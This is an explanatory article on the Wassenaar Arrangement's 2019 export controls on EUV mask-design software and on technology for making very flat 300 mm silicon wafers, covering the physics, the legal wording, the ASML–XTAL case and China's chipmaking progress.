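# The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2019 controls on EUV lithography software and silicon wafer technology

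## How 42 states came to control two chipmaking inputs in December 2019

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. At a meeting in Vienna on 4 and 5 December 2019, its 42 members agreed to expand their common control list to cover two narrow inputs to advanced chipmaking. One is software that designs masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. A mask is the patterned plate whose image a lithography machine projects onto a silicon wafer. The other is the technology for making very flat wafers 300 mm across. In export control law, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

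The United States and the European Union later adopted the same numbers for the two controls in their own laws, 3D003 for the software entry and 3E004 for the wafer entry. The 3 stands for electronics, the D for software and the E for technology. A company needs a licence from its government to export a listed item, and the government may grant or refuse it. Neither entry mentions China or any other country.

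### What the Wassenaar Arrangement is

The Arrangement dates from 1996 and succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which Western states and Japan kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. COCOM had 17 members and lasted from 1950 to 31 March 1994, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. COCOM members could veto one another's exports. The Arrangement's members have no such veto, and its founders included Russia, the successor to COCOM's main target, the Soviet Union. Under its founding text, the Initial Elements, the Arrangement may not be directed against any state or group of states.

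The Arrangement had grown from 33 member states to 42 by 2019. India was the latest to join, in 2017. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the Arrangement as an informal group that makes every decision by consensus, including whether to admit new members. Its decisions are politically but not legally binding. They are not based on a treaty, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that there is no formal way to enforce them.

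*Wassenaar Nations Set New Export Controls* (Meyers, 2020), a short notice in *Arms Control Today*, lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Russia among the Wassenaar Arrangement's members, and China, Iran, Israel and North Korea among the notable absentees. Taiwan, where the largest contract chipmaker, TSMC, has its main factories, is not a member either. Its government follows the Wassenaar list voluntarily, as many other non-member governments do.

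### How an item gets onto the list

*Wassenaar Arrangement Updates* (Griffiths, 2020), a set of slides by the then head of the Arrangement's secretariat, describes how the members change the control list. One government's experts consult their country's industry and draft a proposal. The Experts Group, a committee of specialists from the member states, reviews the proposals during the year; Latvia chaired it in 2019. The plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, decides in early December. The secretariat then publishes the new list, and each government writes the changes into its own law.

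Many proposals fail because every member must agree. In 2019 the members considered about 288 papers containing 102 different proposals, and Griffiths reports that they agreed on about 52 per cent of them. The agreed proposals became part of a dual-use list of more than 1,000 entries.

Members also have written criteria for what belongs there. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) contain the official text, which dates from 1994 and took its present form in 2005. An item should be a "major or key" element in a country's ability to develop, produce, use or improve military capabilities of its own. Members should then weigh four further points:

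- whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the Arrangement
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another export control regime already covers it

Foreign availability matters because a control achieves little if buyers can turn to a supplier elsewhere. In 2019 this criterion favoured controlling the two chip items, since the leading firms in mask software and 300 mm wafers were mostly based in member states, with Taiwan's wafer industry as the main exception. Objective specification was also feasible, because engineers can measure a wafer's flatness and identify the kind of mask a program serves. Effective control is harder because both entries cover things that an engineer can send by e-mail or carry in memory, so customs officers cannot find them by inspecting cargo.

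In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) argues that international export controls on technology assume that governments know whom to target, can control transfers, and can define the items. The selection criteria cover transfers and definitions but not whom to target, which each government decides for itself when it receives a licence application.

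Governments keep much freedom at that point. The licensing guidelines in the same Wassenaar Arrangement collection are non-binding. They allow both decisions on single applications and general licences, which let exporters ship unlimited quantities of an item to a group of countries. Two members could therefore adopt identical wording at different times and treat the same Chinese customer differently. The United States put the two chip entries into force on 5 October 2020. Japan's trade ministry, in its outline of rule changes, *政省令等改正の概要* (METI, 2020), set 27 January 2021 as the date for its update following the previous year's agreements.

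### How a chip layer is printed

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon. The factory builds the circuit on it in layers, dozens for an advanced chip. For each patterned layer, a machine spreads a light-sensitive film, the resist, over the wafer. The lithography machine then shines light on a mask that carries the layer's pattern, and its optics project the pattern onto the resist, usually at a quarter of the size. The light changes the resist chemically where it lands, so that a developing fluid removes some areas and leaves others. Other machines etch away or add material through the gaps. The factory then strips off the remaining resist and starts again with the next mask.

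The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Engineers use a simple formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older method, mainly uses light of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The best DUV machines hold a film of water between lens and wafer and reach an aperture of 1.35, which limits the half-pitch to about 36 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and EUV machines in 2019 had an aperture of 0.33, so their limit was about 10 nm. The half-pitches achieved in production are somewhat larger than these limits.

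EUV light is harder to use because air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. The mask is also a mirror, with a pattern on it. In 2019 only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sold such machines.

DUV machines can print features smaller than their single-exposure limit if the chipmaker splits the pattern of one layer across several masks and exposes the wafer several times. TSMC made its first generation of 7 nm chips this way. A chipmaker without EUV can therefore still make quite advanced chips, but with more steps and more chances of a defect. Each additional exposure takes time and has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres.

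Both 2019 controls relate to the difficulty of printing at this scale. Light blurs and shifts the pattern on its way from mask to wafer, so engineers distort the mask beforehand to get the shape they want. They work out the distortions with computer models, a practice called computational lithography. The projected image is also sharp only within a depth on the order of 100 nm, so a wafer that rises or dips too much will carry a blurred pattern however good the mask is.

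Summaries of the wafer entry often refer to 5 nm production, but the entry itself sets a limit on flatness. Labels such as "5 nm" once corresponded roughly to a dimension on the chip, but for about two decades they have been names for successive generations of manufacturing processes. On a typical 5 nm chip, the transistor gates repeat about every 50 nm and the tightest wires about every 30 nm, and no part of the circuit has to measure 5 nm. A company's 5 nm process does pack transistors more densely than its own 7 nm process, and the first companies to sell 5 nm chips used EUV for the most demanding layers. The label is a poor legal standard, however, because each company decides what to call its process.

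### The plenary of 4–5 December 2019

Greece chaired the meeting, and the chair issued a statement on the outcome under its own name, as had become normal. When the British government published the *Statement issued by the Plenary Chair on the 2018 Outcomes* (2018), it explained that members had failed to agree on a joint public statement that year and in each of the four years before. Members evidently found it easier to agree on the technical details of a control list than on a shared account of their work.

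In the passages of the 2019 statement that Brockmann quotes, the chair lists "technology for the production of substrates for high-end integrated circuits" and "lithography equipment and technology" among the new controls. "Substrates" here means the wafers. The second phrase does not specify that the members had added software for EUV masks. Accounts of national law are clearer. For example, *Export Regulations Revised to Add Emerging Technologies*, a summary of the American rule by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists "computational lithography software" for EUV masks and technology for finishing wafers for 5 nm production. The plenary also added controls on cyber-warfare software, communications monitoring, digital forensic tools, sub-orbital craft and hybrid machine tools.

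Contemporaries paid more attention to those other items. Speaking in Tokyo two months later, Griffiths illustrated the 2019 changes with four examples, three on cyber and one on sub-orbital vehicles. Brockmann considered the surveillance and cyber-warfare controls the Arrangement's most significant additions of the year. Neither treated the chip entries as a turning point. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the pandemic kept the plenary from meeting again until the end of November 2022.

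### Who proposed the two chip items

The public record does not show which state proposed either entry. Members keep their proposals confidential, and the official notices of changes are of little help. The secretariat posted the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to Lists (2019)* (2019) on 6 December, the day after the plenary closed. Such summaries are meant to show changes to the text. The previous year's table, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2018), has columns for the item and comments but none for the country that proposed the change.

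Circumstantial evidence suggests that the United States proposed the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the US government to identify "emerging technologies" that matter for national security, control them at home, and propose them to the international regimes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on candidates that year, but issued no broad set of controls until October 2020, when it adopted six items from the Wassenaar plenary, including the two chip entries. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) suggested that the delay may have been partly due to BIS's successful efforts to have the controls adopted multilaterally first.

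This is a reasonable guess from the timing, but the firm cites no proposal paper to support it. Another law firm, Dechert, observed in *New Export Controls* (2020) that BIS presented the new rule as following from the Wassenaar decisions and did not respond to the comments it had collected from industry. Even if the United States backed all six items, another government with a chip industry could have drafted one of them. Any such draft would also have needed the consent of every other member, including Russia.

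### The reported aim

The idea that the controls were designed with particular countries in mind comes from a Kyodo news agency report, which The Japan Times carried in February 2020. Kyodo reported that the 42 states had agreed to control "military-grade software" and manufacturing technology for "weapons-capable chip parts", and that the move was "apparently aimed" at keeping military technology from states like China, North Korea and Iran.

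Kyodo attributed the news of the agreement, and its purpose of countering cyberattacks and other threats, to unnamed sources. Its sentence about China, North Korea and Iran has no attribution of its own, and the word "apparently" marks it as an inference. *Military Chips Under Export Control*, a longer retelling on the Israeli security news site iHLS, reports that the sources spoke of "invisible weapons", meaning communications surveillance and digital forensics. The background in that version is also about cyber threats: the standoff between the United States and Iran, and attacks on the Japanese companies Mitsubishi Electric and NEC. This evidence suggests that the stated worry about hostile states was mainly about the cyber items, and that the chip items were simply part of the same package.

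Other outlets repeated the story without adding independent evidence about the aim. Military Periscope's *Arms Export Group Agrees To Expand Controls On Cyber Tech* (2020) credits Kyodo, as does Meyers for the likely effect on chip companies. By late February, Defense Mirror's *Planned Export Restrictions on Military-Grade Semiconductors Worry China* (2020) was reporting that the 42 states planned to restrict exports of "weapon-capable" semiconductors. It cited a figure from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* of about 6 billion yuan (about $853 million) for China's military semiconductors. But the two entries cover a design tool and a body of know-how that commercial chipmakers use to make processors for phones and data centres, not finished chips.

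Some governments may well have had China in mind when they voted for the entries. China was the largest country outside the Arrangement with a serious programme to build its own chip industry, and the selection criteria refer to "indigenous" development and production. A common policy against China is less likely, since Russia had to agree to the text. The members adopted two technical descriptions and left each licensing authority to decide whom to refuse.

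## Software that designs masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography

The software entry (3D003) covers programs that calculate how to distort the pattern on an EUV mask so that it prints correctly. Chip designers generally leave this step to the chipmaker, which corrects their drawings for its own machines and materials.

### How the software works

The program starts with the target, the set of shapes that one layer should have on the finished wafer. It first simulates what the machine would print if the mask were an exact copy of the target. Engineers commonly calculate the brightness I at each point of the wafer with a sum of this kind:

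I(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ |(hₖ ⊗ m)(x, y)|²

Here m is the mask pattern. Each hₖ is a blurring function derived from the light source and the optics, wₖ is the weight given to that function, and ⊗ applies the blur to the mask. A second model predicts how the resist responds. In the simplest version, the resist changes wherever I exceeds a threshold, and the boundary of that area is the predicted edge of the printed shape. Engineers tune both models until the predictions match measurements from test wafers, so a developer needs access to wafers printed on the right kind of machine.

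Next, the program compares the predicted shapes with the target. It cuts every edge into short segments and measures how far each one would print from its intended place. If the end of a line would print 4 nm short, the program lengthens the line on the mask and simulates again, repeating until the remaining errors are tolerable. Engineers call this optical proximity correction.

An isolated line prints differently from the same line in a dense row, and moving its edges does not always correct the difference. The program may therefore place thin bars, called assist features, beside the line. The bars are too narrow to print, but they make the light around the line behave more as it would in a row. A more demanding method, inverse lithography, starts from the desired result and searches for mask shapes that would produce it. These shapes are often curved.

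The program can also choose the angles from which the lithography machine illuminates the mask. The best angles depend on the pattern, so source-mask optimisation searches for the illumination and the mask shapes together. Chipmakers usually do this on a small sample of difficult patterns, because one illumination setting has to work for the whole layer.

In the last step, verification, the program simulates the corrected mask again with small errors in the focus, the amount of light and the mask itself. It flags places where a line might break or two lines might merge. One layer of a large chip can contain billions of shapes, so chipmakers spread the calculation over thousands of processors.

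### What EUV adds

The American rule of 5 October 2020 (Federal Register, 2020) justifies the control by listing problems that software has to model for EUV, but does not explain them. Most arise because an EUV mask is a mirror with a raised pattern on top.

**Three-dimensional mask effects.** The light-absorbing pattern on a typical EUV mask is about 60 nm thick, more than four times the wavelength of the light. On a DUV mask the pattern is only about a third of a wavelength thick, so engineers can often treat it as a flat stencil, represented by m in the formula above. EUV light interacts with the side walls of the pattern and penetrates the mirror below. As a result, dense and isolated lines have different positions of best focus, and some features shift sideways. The program has to calculate how light travels through the three-dimensional structure, or use a fast approximation.

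EUV masks are mirrors, so the machine lights them at about 6 degrees from the perpendicular to reflect the light into separate optics. The machine exposes one curved strip at a time, and the direction of the light turns gradually from one end of the strip to the other. Identical shapes in different parts of a chip can therefore need different corrections.

**Shadowing** occurs because the light strikes the mask at an angle. In an opening between two absorbing walls, one wall shades the incoming light and the other blocks part of the reflected light. By simple geometry, the combined loss is 2 × 60 nm × tan 6°, or about 13 nm on the mask and 3 nm on the wafer. Lines that run along the direction of the light lose much less. A 3 nm difference between horizontal and vertical lines is serious when the tightest wires are about 15 nm wide.

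**Flare** is stray light scattered over distances of millimetres by tiny bumps on the machine's mirrors. For the same roughness, scattering grows with the inverse square of the wavelength, so it is about 200 times stronger at 13.5 nm than at 193 nm. Although manufacturers polish EUV mirrors to nearly atomic smoothness, a few per cent of the light is still scattered. The program maps how much of the mask is open in each area of the chip and adjusts each shape for the stray light it will receive.

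Neighbouring shapes alter each other's images, as they do in DUV. These **proximity effects** were at first easier to manage in EUV, though still far too large to ignore, because wires that repeat every 30 nm correspond to a k₁ of about 0.37 on 2019 machines, well above the physical limit of 0.25.

**Stochastic effects** are random variations in the printed pattern. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 photons land on a square 10 nm wide. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, the number absorbed varies by chance by about 5 per cent from one square to the next. This causes rough edges and, occasionally, a missing hole or two holes that merge. Software cannot predict where a particular failure will occur, but it can estimate how often failures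 will happen and make them rarer by choosing mask shapes that give a sharper boundary between light and dark.

The last item on the American list, source-mask optimisation, is a remedy rather than a problem. The list supports the case for a separate EUV entry fairly well, since a program written for flat DUV masks would model the first four effects incorrectly. But much of the remaining code, such as the routines that split up edges and check results, works for both EUV and DUV masks.

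### The wording of the entry

3D003 covers computational lithography software "specially designed" for the "development" of patterns on EUV masks, also called reticles. Computational lithography means computer modelling to "predict, correct, optimize and verify imaging performance" across varying patterns, processes and system conditions. The EU adopted the same wording in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020).

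In export control law, "development" covers every stage before serial production, including design, analysis, layouts and prototypes, so it includes all the steps described above. Programs that run a mask-writing machine or inspect a finished mask are used in production, so this entry does not cover them.

The phrase "specially designed" is harder to apply. American regulations define it through a long test, which covers items whose development gave them the properties that matter for the control, then excludes some of them. The EU list does not define it. The phrase clearly covers a module that models shadows on EUV masks, but it is less clear whether it covers a large program that corrects both DUV and EUV masks. A supplier of such a program has good reason to sell the EUV functions separately, so that it can ship the rest without a dispute over the phrase.

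### What the entry replaced

The 2019 software control revised an existing entry, 3D003, which had covered "physics-based" simulation software for developing the processes that turn a mask pattern into a physical structure on the chip. The Federal Register lists 3D003 among the revised entries and lists only the wafer entry as new, but summaries of the 2019 changes, including the American government's own, describe the software control as an addition.

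| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the software | Developing manufacturing processes | Developing patterns on masks |
| Steps covered | Lithography, etching and deposition | Lithography |
| Light | Any wavelength | EUV only |
| Type of model | Physics-based only | Any computer model |

The new text is wider in one respect. Under the old definition, a "physics-based" program computed a chain of physical causes and effects from properties such as temperature and pressure. Mask-correction programs rely partly on formulas fitted to measurements, and increasingly on machine learning, so a supplier could have argued that they fell outside that definition, or that correcting a mask is different from developing a process. Neither argument works for EUV under the new entry.

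The new entry is narrower in other respects. It no longer covers simulators for etching, deposition or DUV lithography, and the other software entries in the European Commission's new list contain no general replacement. The old entry had no wavelength limit, so it already covered physics-based simulation of EUV printing. The members therefore replaced a broad control on one type of program with a more specific control on another. The American rule gives no reason for dropping the older coverage.

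The members' 2019 decision to remove simulators of etching and deposition from the list matters for chipmakers without EUV, because they depend heavily on these steps and the simulators help engineers develop them. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, for example, a factory prints a line, deposits a thin film on its sides and then removes the line, which leaves two finer lines. Doing this twice gives four lines for each original one. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei has filed patents on this method, which might let it make advanced chips without EUV.

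### DUV software

Chinese foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, reached the 7 nm class with DUV. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes these chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before restrictions took effect. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. It adds that SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has been attempting 5 nm but apparently cannot yet make enough working chips per wafer.

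A factory that divides one layer among several masks needs computational lithography software to assign each shape to a mask and then correct each mask separately. The new entry does not cover this software if the masks are for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography.

The Wassenaar list also controlled EUV machines but not DUV machines. The European Commission's version covers lithography machines that use wavelengths below 193 nm, which includes all EUV machines, and others if they can print features of 45 nm or less. For this test, the feature size is 0.35 times the wavelength, divided by the numerical aperture. For the best DUV machines, the result is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nm, which is just outside the control. Leaving out DUV software was therefore consistent with the rest of the list, even though both omissions favoured the method that Chinese foundries were using.

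One possible exception is software written only for certain masks that the list treats as equipment. These include some phase-shift masks for DUV, which sharpen the image by delaying part of the light. Another entry, 3D001, covers software specially designed to develop or produce that equipment, and read literally, it could cover such a program. But a general DUV program serves many other masks too, and the members would have had less need for an EUV entry if they had thought that 3D001 already covered mask-design software. In 2024, the United States addressed part of the DUV gap with its own software controls.

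### Know-how for writing the software

An export control on software usually has a companion control on the technology for creating it. Without one, a company could need a licence to send a program abroad but not to explain how to write it. The general technology entry for electronics, 3E001, covers technology for developing and producing the equipment and materials in sections 3A, 3B and 3C. It does not mention section 3D, which lists software.

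American law has the same gap. Its 3E001 refers to "commodities" in the same three sections, with some exceptions, and American export rules exclude software from the definition of a commodity. The omission was avoidable. The American rule that introduced the new 3D003 also added a control on surveillance software, and it extended the matching telecommunications technology entry, 5E001, to cover know-how for that software, but it did not extend 3E001 in the same way.

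Some know-how is still controlled. Source code counts as software, so exporting the source code of an EUV mask program requires a licence under 3D003. Because section 3B lists EUV machines and certain masks, information needed to develop or produce them falls under 3E001. The programmer's expertise appears to remain outside the controls. It consists of knowing how to approximate the three-dimensional mask quickly, fit the resist model and organise the calculation. Researchers have published a good deal of this, and published information is generally free of control. The unpublished part is more valuable, and a dispute in California shows how it can spread.

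### ASML, XTAL and Dongfang Jingyuan

Three companies dominate the market for mask-correction software: ASML, through its Californian subsidiary Brion; Synopsys, an American supplier of chip-design software; and Siemens of Germany, which bought the American company Mentor Graphics in 2017. All three do much of this work in the United States, so American licensing matters more than the parent companies' nationalities suggest. ASML also has the advantage of making the machines that the software has to model. Its annual report (ASML, 2023) describes the company's business as integrating lithography systems with computational tools, measurement and process control.

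In 2014 a group of senior employees at ASML's Californian subsidiary took secret software and other information, according to the Belgian trade publication Computable. Their leader, Zongchang Yu, started XTAL in Silicon Valley. ASML sued XTAL for theft of trade secrets, and the case went to trial in California in 2018. The trial received little attention at the time, according to an account on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ASML won $845 million in 2019. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes this as a judgment against a former engineer, but ASML's statements name XTAL, which went bankrupt.

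ASML's lawyer told the court that Yu had founded a second company, Dongfang Jingyuan Electron, in Beijing within a month of founding XTAL, and that the two companies worked together to transfer ASML's technology to China. Fudzilla reported this under the misleading headline *ASML sues Dongfang Jingyuan Electron*, although the lawsuit was against XTAL. Computable instead says Yu founded the Beijing company after XTAL collapsed. If the lawyer is right, the Chinese company was part of the plan from the start, but this is one litigant's claim.

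Dongfang Jingyuan survived. Bloomberg News' *ASML Warns Chinese Rival May Be Infringing Its Trade Secrets* (2022) quotes ASML's annual report as saying that ASML learned in early 2021 that the company was marketing products in China that might infringe ASML's rights. ASML asked certain customers not to help the company and informed the Chinese authorities, who had named Dongfang Jingyuan a "little giant", a label for promising smaller technology firms. Tom's Hardware's *ASML Asks Customers to Snub Suspected Patent-Infringing Chinese Rival* notes that ASML had not taken the company to court at that point.

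The XTAL affair began in 2014, six years before the software entry took effect and five years before chipmakers sold the first chips made with EUV. Mask software sold commercially at the time was for DUV, which the entry does not cover. A licence requirement might have added a penalty for taking EUV code abroad, but employees who intended to steal software would not have applied for a licence. The case also shows that China had a company in this field well before the control existed.

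Recent reporting on Chinese software gives little sign of how far such companies have come with EUV. Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, describes a Chinese supplier buying other companies to fill gaps in verifying circuits, arranging them on the chip and simplifying their logic. These steps all come before mask correction.

### China's EUV machines

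ASML confirmed to Reuters that no customer in China has ever bought an EUV machine. The United States began to press the Netherlands about such sales in 2018. The Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence for a sale to China when it lapsed in 2019. The software entry thus came after customers in China were already unable to buy the machine.

China has since tried to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and contained parts from older ASML machines. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, and the researchers were struggling to obtain optics comparable to those Zeiss supplies to ASML. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

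By August 2026 the prototype had still produced no chips, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. He put Chinese production of DUV machines at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. In October the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source, which it said used 90 per cent domestic components. Commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the new source is three to five years from mass production. The experts consulted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that such announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions were futile.

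The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expects Chinese EUV machines to be in commercial-scale use in the late 2030s, based on two estimates from ASML's history. The industry took 23 years to get from the start of commercial development in 1997 to the first 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. Adding 23 years to a Chinese start in 2015 or 2021 gives 2038 or 2044. Alternatively, the Shenzhen prototype may resemble the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production. Counting from 2025, that gives 2037 to 2039. Both estimates rely on ASML's experience alone. China can copy solutions that ASML had to discover, but it lacks ASML's suppliers, and the chipmakers available to test its machines are less experienced.

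### When the control could bind

Chinese chipmakers have had little production use for EUV mask software so far. They could use a foreign program to train engineers or study future designs, and being refused a licence would slow that work somewhat but would not reduce the number of chips they can make today.

That could change once a Chinese machine prints wafers reliably enough for experiments, which would be between 2028 and 2030 by the project's own targets. The first test patterns will probably be simple enough to correct with modest tools, but a full commercial chip is much more demanding. The control would matter most if the machines were ready for production before Chinese software was.

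Software developers can write the basic program now, without an EUV machine, and improve it on DUV masks, for which Chinese foundries provide plenty of work. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI coding agents could also help with computational lithography. But developers lack measurements from EUV test wafers, which they need to tune their models properly. Until they have those measurements, the embargo on machines also holds back Chinese software, probably more than the software entry does.

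## Know-how for making very flat 300 mm silicon wafers

The wafer entry (3E004) covers part of the know-how for making 300 mm silicon wafers. Most chipmakers buy wafers from specialised manufacturers, so the control mainly affects companies that want to become wafer suppliers. Flat wafers help DUV machines as well as EUV ones, so the entry could matter to Chinese chip production long before China has a working EUV machine.

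### From crystal to polished wafer

Wafer makers start with polysilicon, which is silicon refined to a purity of at least 99.999999999 per cent. They melt it in a quartz crucible, dip a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull the seed upwards. Silicon freezes onto the seed and continues its atomic pattern, so the whole ingot is one crystal. An ingot for 300 mm wafers is about 2 metres long and weighs about 270 kg, according to SIA (2025), a submission to the US government by the American semiconductor industry's trade association.

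The manufacturer grinds the ingot to an even diameter and saws it into wafers, which come out rough and slightly wavy. After bevelling the edges to prevent chipping, it grinds or laps both faces. Grinding uses wheels with abrasive fixed in them, while lapping uses loose abrasive between two plates. Either method removes much of the saw damage and makes the faces more nearly parallel. A chemical etch then dissolves the remaining damaged layer.

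The next step is polishing. *Manufacturing process*, by the Japanese wafer maker Carlit, describes bonding each wafer to a ceramic plate and polishing it to a mirror finish, but makers of 300 mm wafers usually polish both faces at once. The wafers sit in holes in thin carriers between two large rotating plates covered with pads and wetted with a slurry of very fine particles. This evens out each wafer's thickness. The outer edge is the hardest part to keep flat, because the soft pads tend to press harder there and round it off. A last, gentle polish of the front reduces roughness, and the manufacturer then cleans the wafer and measures it at thousands of points.

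Of these steps, SIA credits grinding (or lapping) and double-side polishing with improving flatness. For logic chips, the manufacturer often then grows a thin layer of new silicon on the polished surface. This step, called epitaxy, can make the wafer less flat. If the thickness of a 2-micrometre layer varied by 1 per cent within a small area, it would add a height difference of 20 nm.

### Why a few nanometres matter

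The depth within which the projected image stays sharp, called the depth of focus, follows from the wavelength λ and the numerical aperture NA:

depth of focus ≈ k₂ × λ / NA²

The factor k₂ depends on the process. With k₂ at 1, the EUV machines of 2019 had a depth of focus of 13.5 nm / 0.33², or about 124 nm, compared with about 100 nm for the best DUV machines. Not all of this is available for unevenness in the wafer, because the machine's focusing errors and the uneven surface left by earlier layers take up some of it. A height difference of 20 nm takes up about a sixth of the EUV depth of focus.

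The lithography machine clamps each wafer to a flat support, which removes most of the wafer's bending. Variations in thickness remain and raise or lower parts of the front surface. For this reason, *Interferometry for wafer dimensional metrology* (2007) counts thickness variation against the depth of focus but treats the wafer's overall shape mainly as a handling problem.

The industry had long expected to need flatter wafers. *Manufacture and Metrology of 300 mm Silicon Wafers with Ultra-Low Thickness Variations*, by Griesmann, Wang and colleagues, cites a 2006 industry roadmap that put the flatness limit below 45 nm by 2010 and possibly at 25 nm by 2015. Another edition projected about 14 nm by 2020. By that standard, the 20 nm limit that Wassenaar members chose in 2019 was demanding but not extreme.

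### The threshold and how to calculate it

The entry controls technology "required" for slicing, grinding and polishing silicon wafers 300 mm in diameter to achieve an SFQR of 20 nm or less "at any site of 26 mm × 8 mm" on the front surface. The edge exclusion, a ring around the rim left out of the measurement, may be at most 2 mm wide. A difference of 20 nm over 26 mm is proportionally the same as 1 mm over 1.3 km.

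SFQR stands for Site Front least sQuares Range. The technical note in the European Commission's list defines it using a least-squares fit, which finds the plane that minimizes the sum of the squared height differences between the plane and the surface of each site. The SFQR is the highest deviation from that plane minus the lowest. Subtracting the plane makes sense because a lithography machine can raise and tilt the wafer as it exposes each area, which corrects a steady slope but not a small bump.

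A one-dimensional example, with a line in place of the plane, shows the calculation. Suppose that an engineer measures the height at five evenly spaced points:

| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured height (nm) | 10 | 18 | 31 | 22 | 29 |
| Best-fitting line (nm) | 13.6 | 17.8 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| Deviation (nm) | −3.6 | 0.2 | 9.0 | −4.2 | −1.4 |

The mean height is 22 nm. To get the slope, the engineer multiplies each position by its height, adds the results (42) and divides by the sum of the squared positions (10), which gives 4.2 nm per step. The deviations run from −4.2 to 9.0, a range of 13.2 nm. This site meets the threshold, although the measured heights span 21 nm.

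If the middle point is 43 nm instead of 31 nm, the slope stays the same but the mean rises to 24.4 nm. The middle point then lies 18.6 nm above the new line and the lowest deviation is −6.6 nm, so the range is 25.2 nm and the site fails.

### Why the members chose flatness

The American rule in the Federal Register names two measures of wafer quality, SFQR and localized light scatter, which is a count of the surface particles and pits that scatter a beam of light. According to the rule, the Wassenaar members judged SFQR to be the "dominant parameter" for a wafer's precision. They considered an SFQR of 20 nm the minimum guaranteed quality for chips with a feature size of 5 nm or less, taking into account the share of chips that work. The rule includes no calculation to support either judgement.

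A Chinese company's plans suggest that flatness is not always what separates an advanced wafer from an ordinary one. National Silicon Industry Group (NSIG) owns Zing Semiconductor, a maker of 300 mm wafers in Shanghai. In a reply to the Shanghai stock exchange in April 2021, NSIG compared a production line mainly for chips of 28 nm and above with a planned line mainly for 20 to 14 nm:

| Maximum value | Earlier line | Planned line |
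|---|---|---|
| Local flatness | 40 nm | 35 nm |
| Warp | 50 μm | 15 μm |
| Bow | 50 μm | 10 μm |
| Metal atoms per cm², for each metal | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Particles on the surface | 70 (at 37 nm) | 50 (at 26 nm) |

The flatness limit tightened by only an eighth, while the limit on metal contamination fell by nine-tenths. The wafer entry's 20 nm threshold is much stricter than 35 nm, so flatness may matter more at that level. Flatness is also easy to define and measure, which suits a legal text. But a manufacturer could meet the threshold and still have wafers too dirty for an advanced chip.

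### One site or every site?

The words "at any site" can be read in two ways. They could mean that a process is controlled if it achieves 20 nm at some site on the wafer. This would make the control very broad, because even an ordinary wafer may have a few exceptionally flat sites. They could also mean that every site has to meet the limit.

Industry practice and the stated purpose both favour the stricter test. *Double-sided polishing process for producing a multiplicity of silicon semiconductor wafers* (Altmann, Heilmaier and colleagues, 2005), a patent on polishing both faces at once, uses SFQRmax, the value at the worst of the wafer's 26 mm by 8 mm sites. The American rule also refers to minimum guaranteed quality, which would make little sense if one good site were enough.

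Commercial specifications avoid the ambiguity by giving the share of sites that must pass. Silicon Valley Microelectronics' *Ultra Flat Wafers*, for example, sets it at 100 per cent. The wafer entry gives no share. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 300 sites, so if each had an independent 99 per cent chance of passing, only about 5 per cent of wafers would pass at every site. In practice failures cluster near the edge, but an exporter could still argue that a process with one bad site on most wafers lies outside the control. The entry also doesn't specify how many wafers in a batch must meet the limit before a process "achieves" it.

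### What the entry leaves free

In American and EU export law, the word "required" further limits the control to the part of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the stated performance. A company may therefore explain in general how to saw or polish silicon without a licence under this entry. The entry does cover a recipe of pads, slurry, pressures and speeds that makes a wafer flat to within 20 nm.

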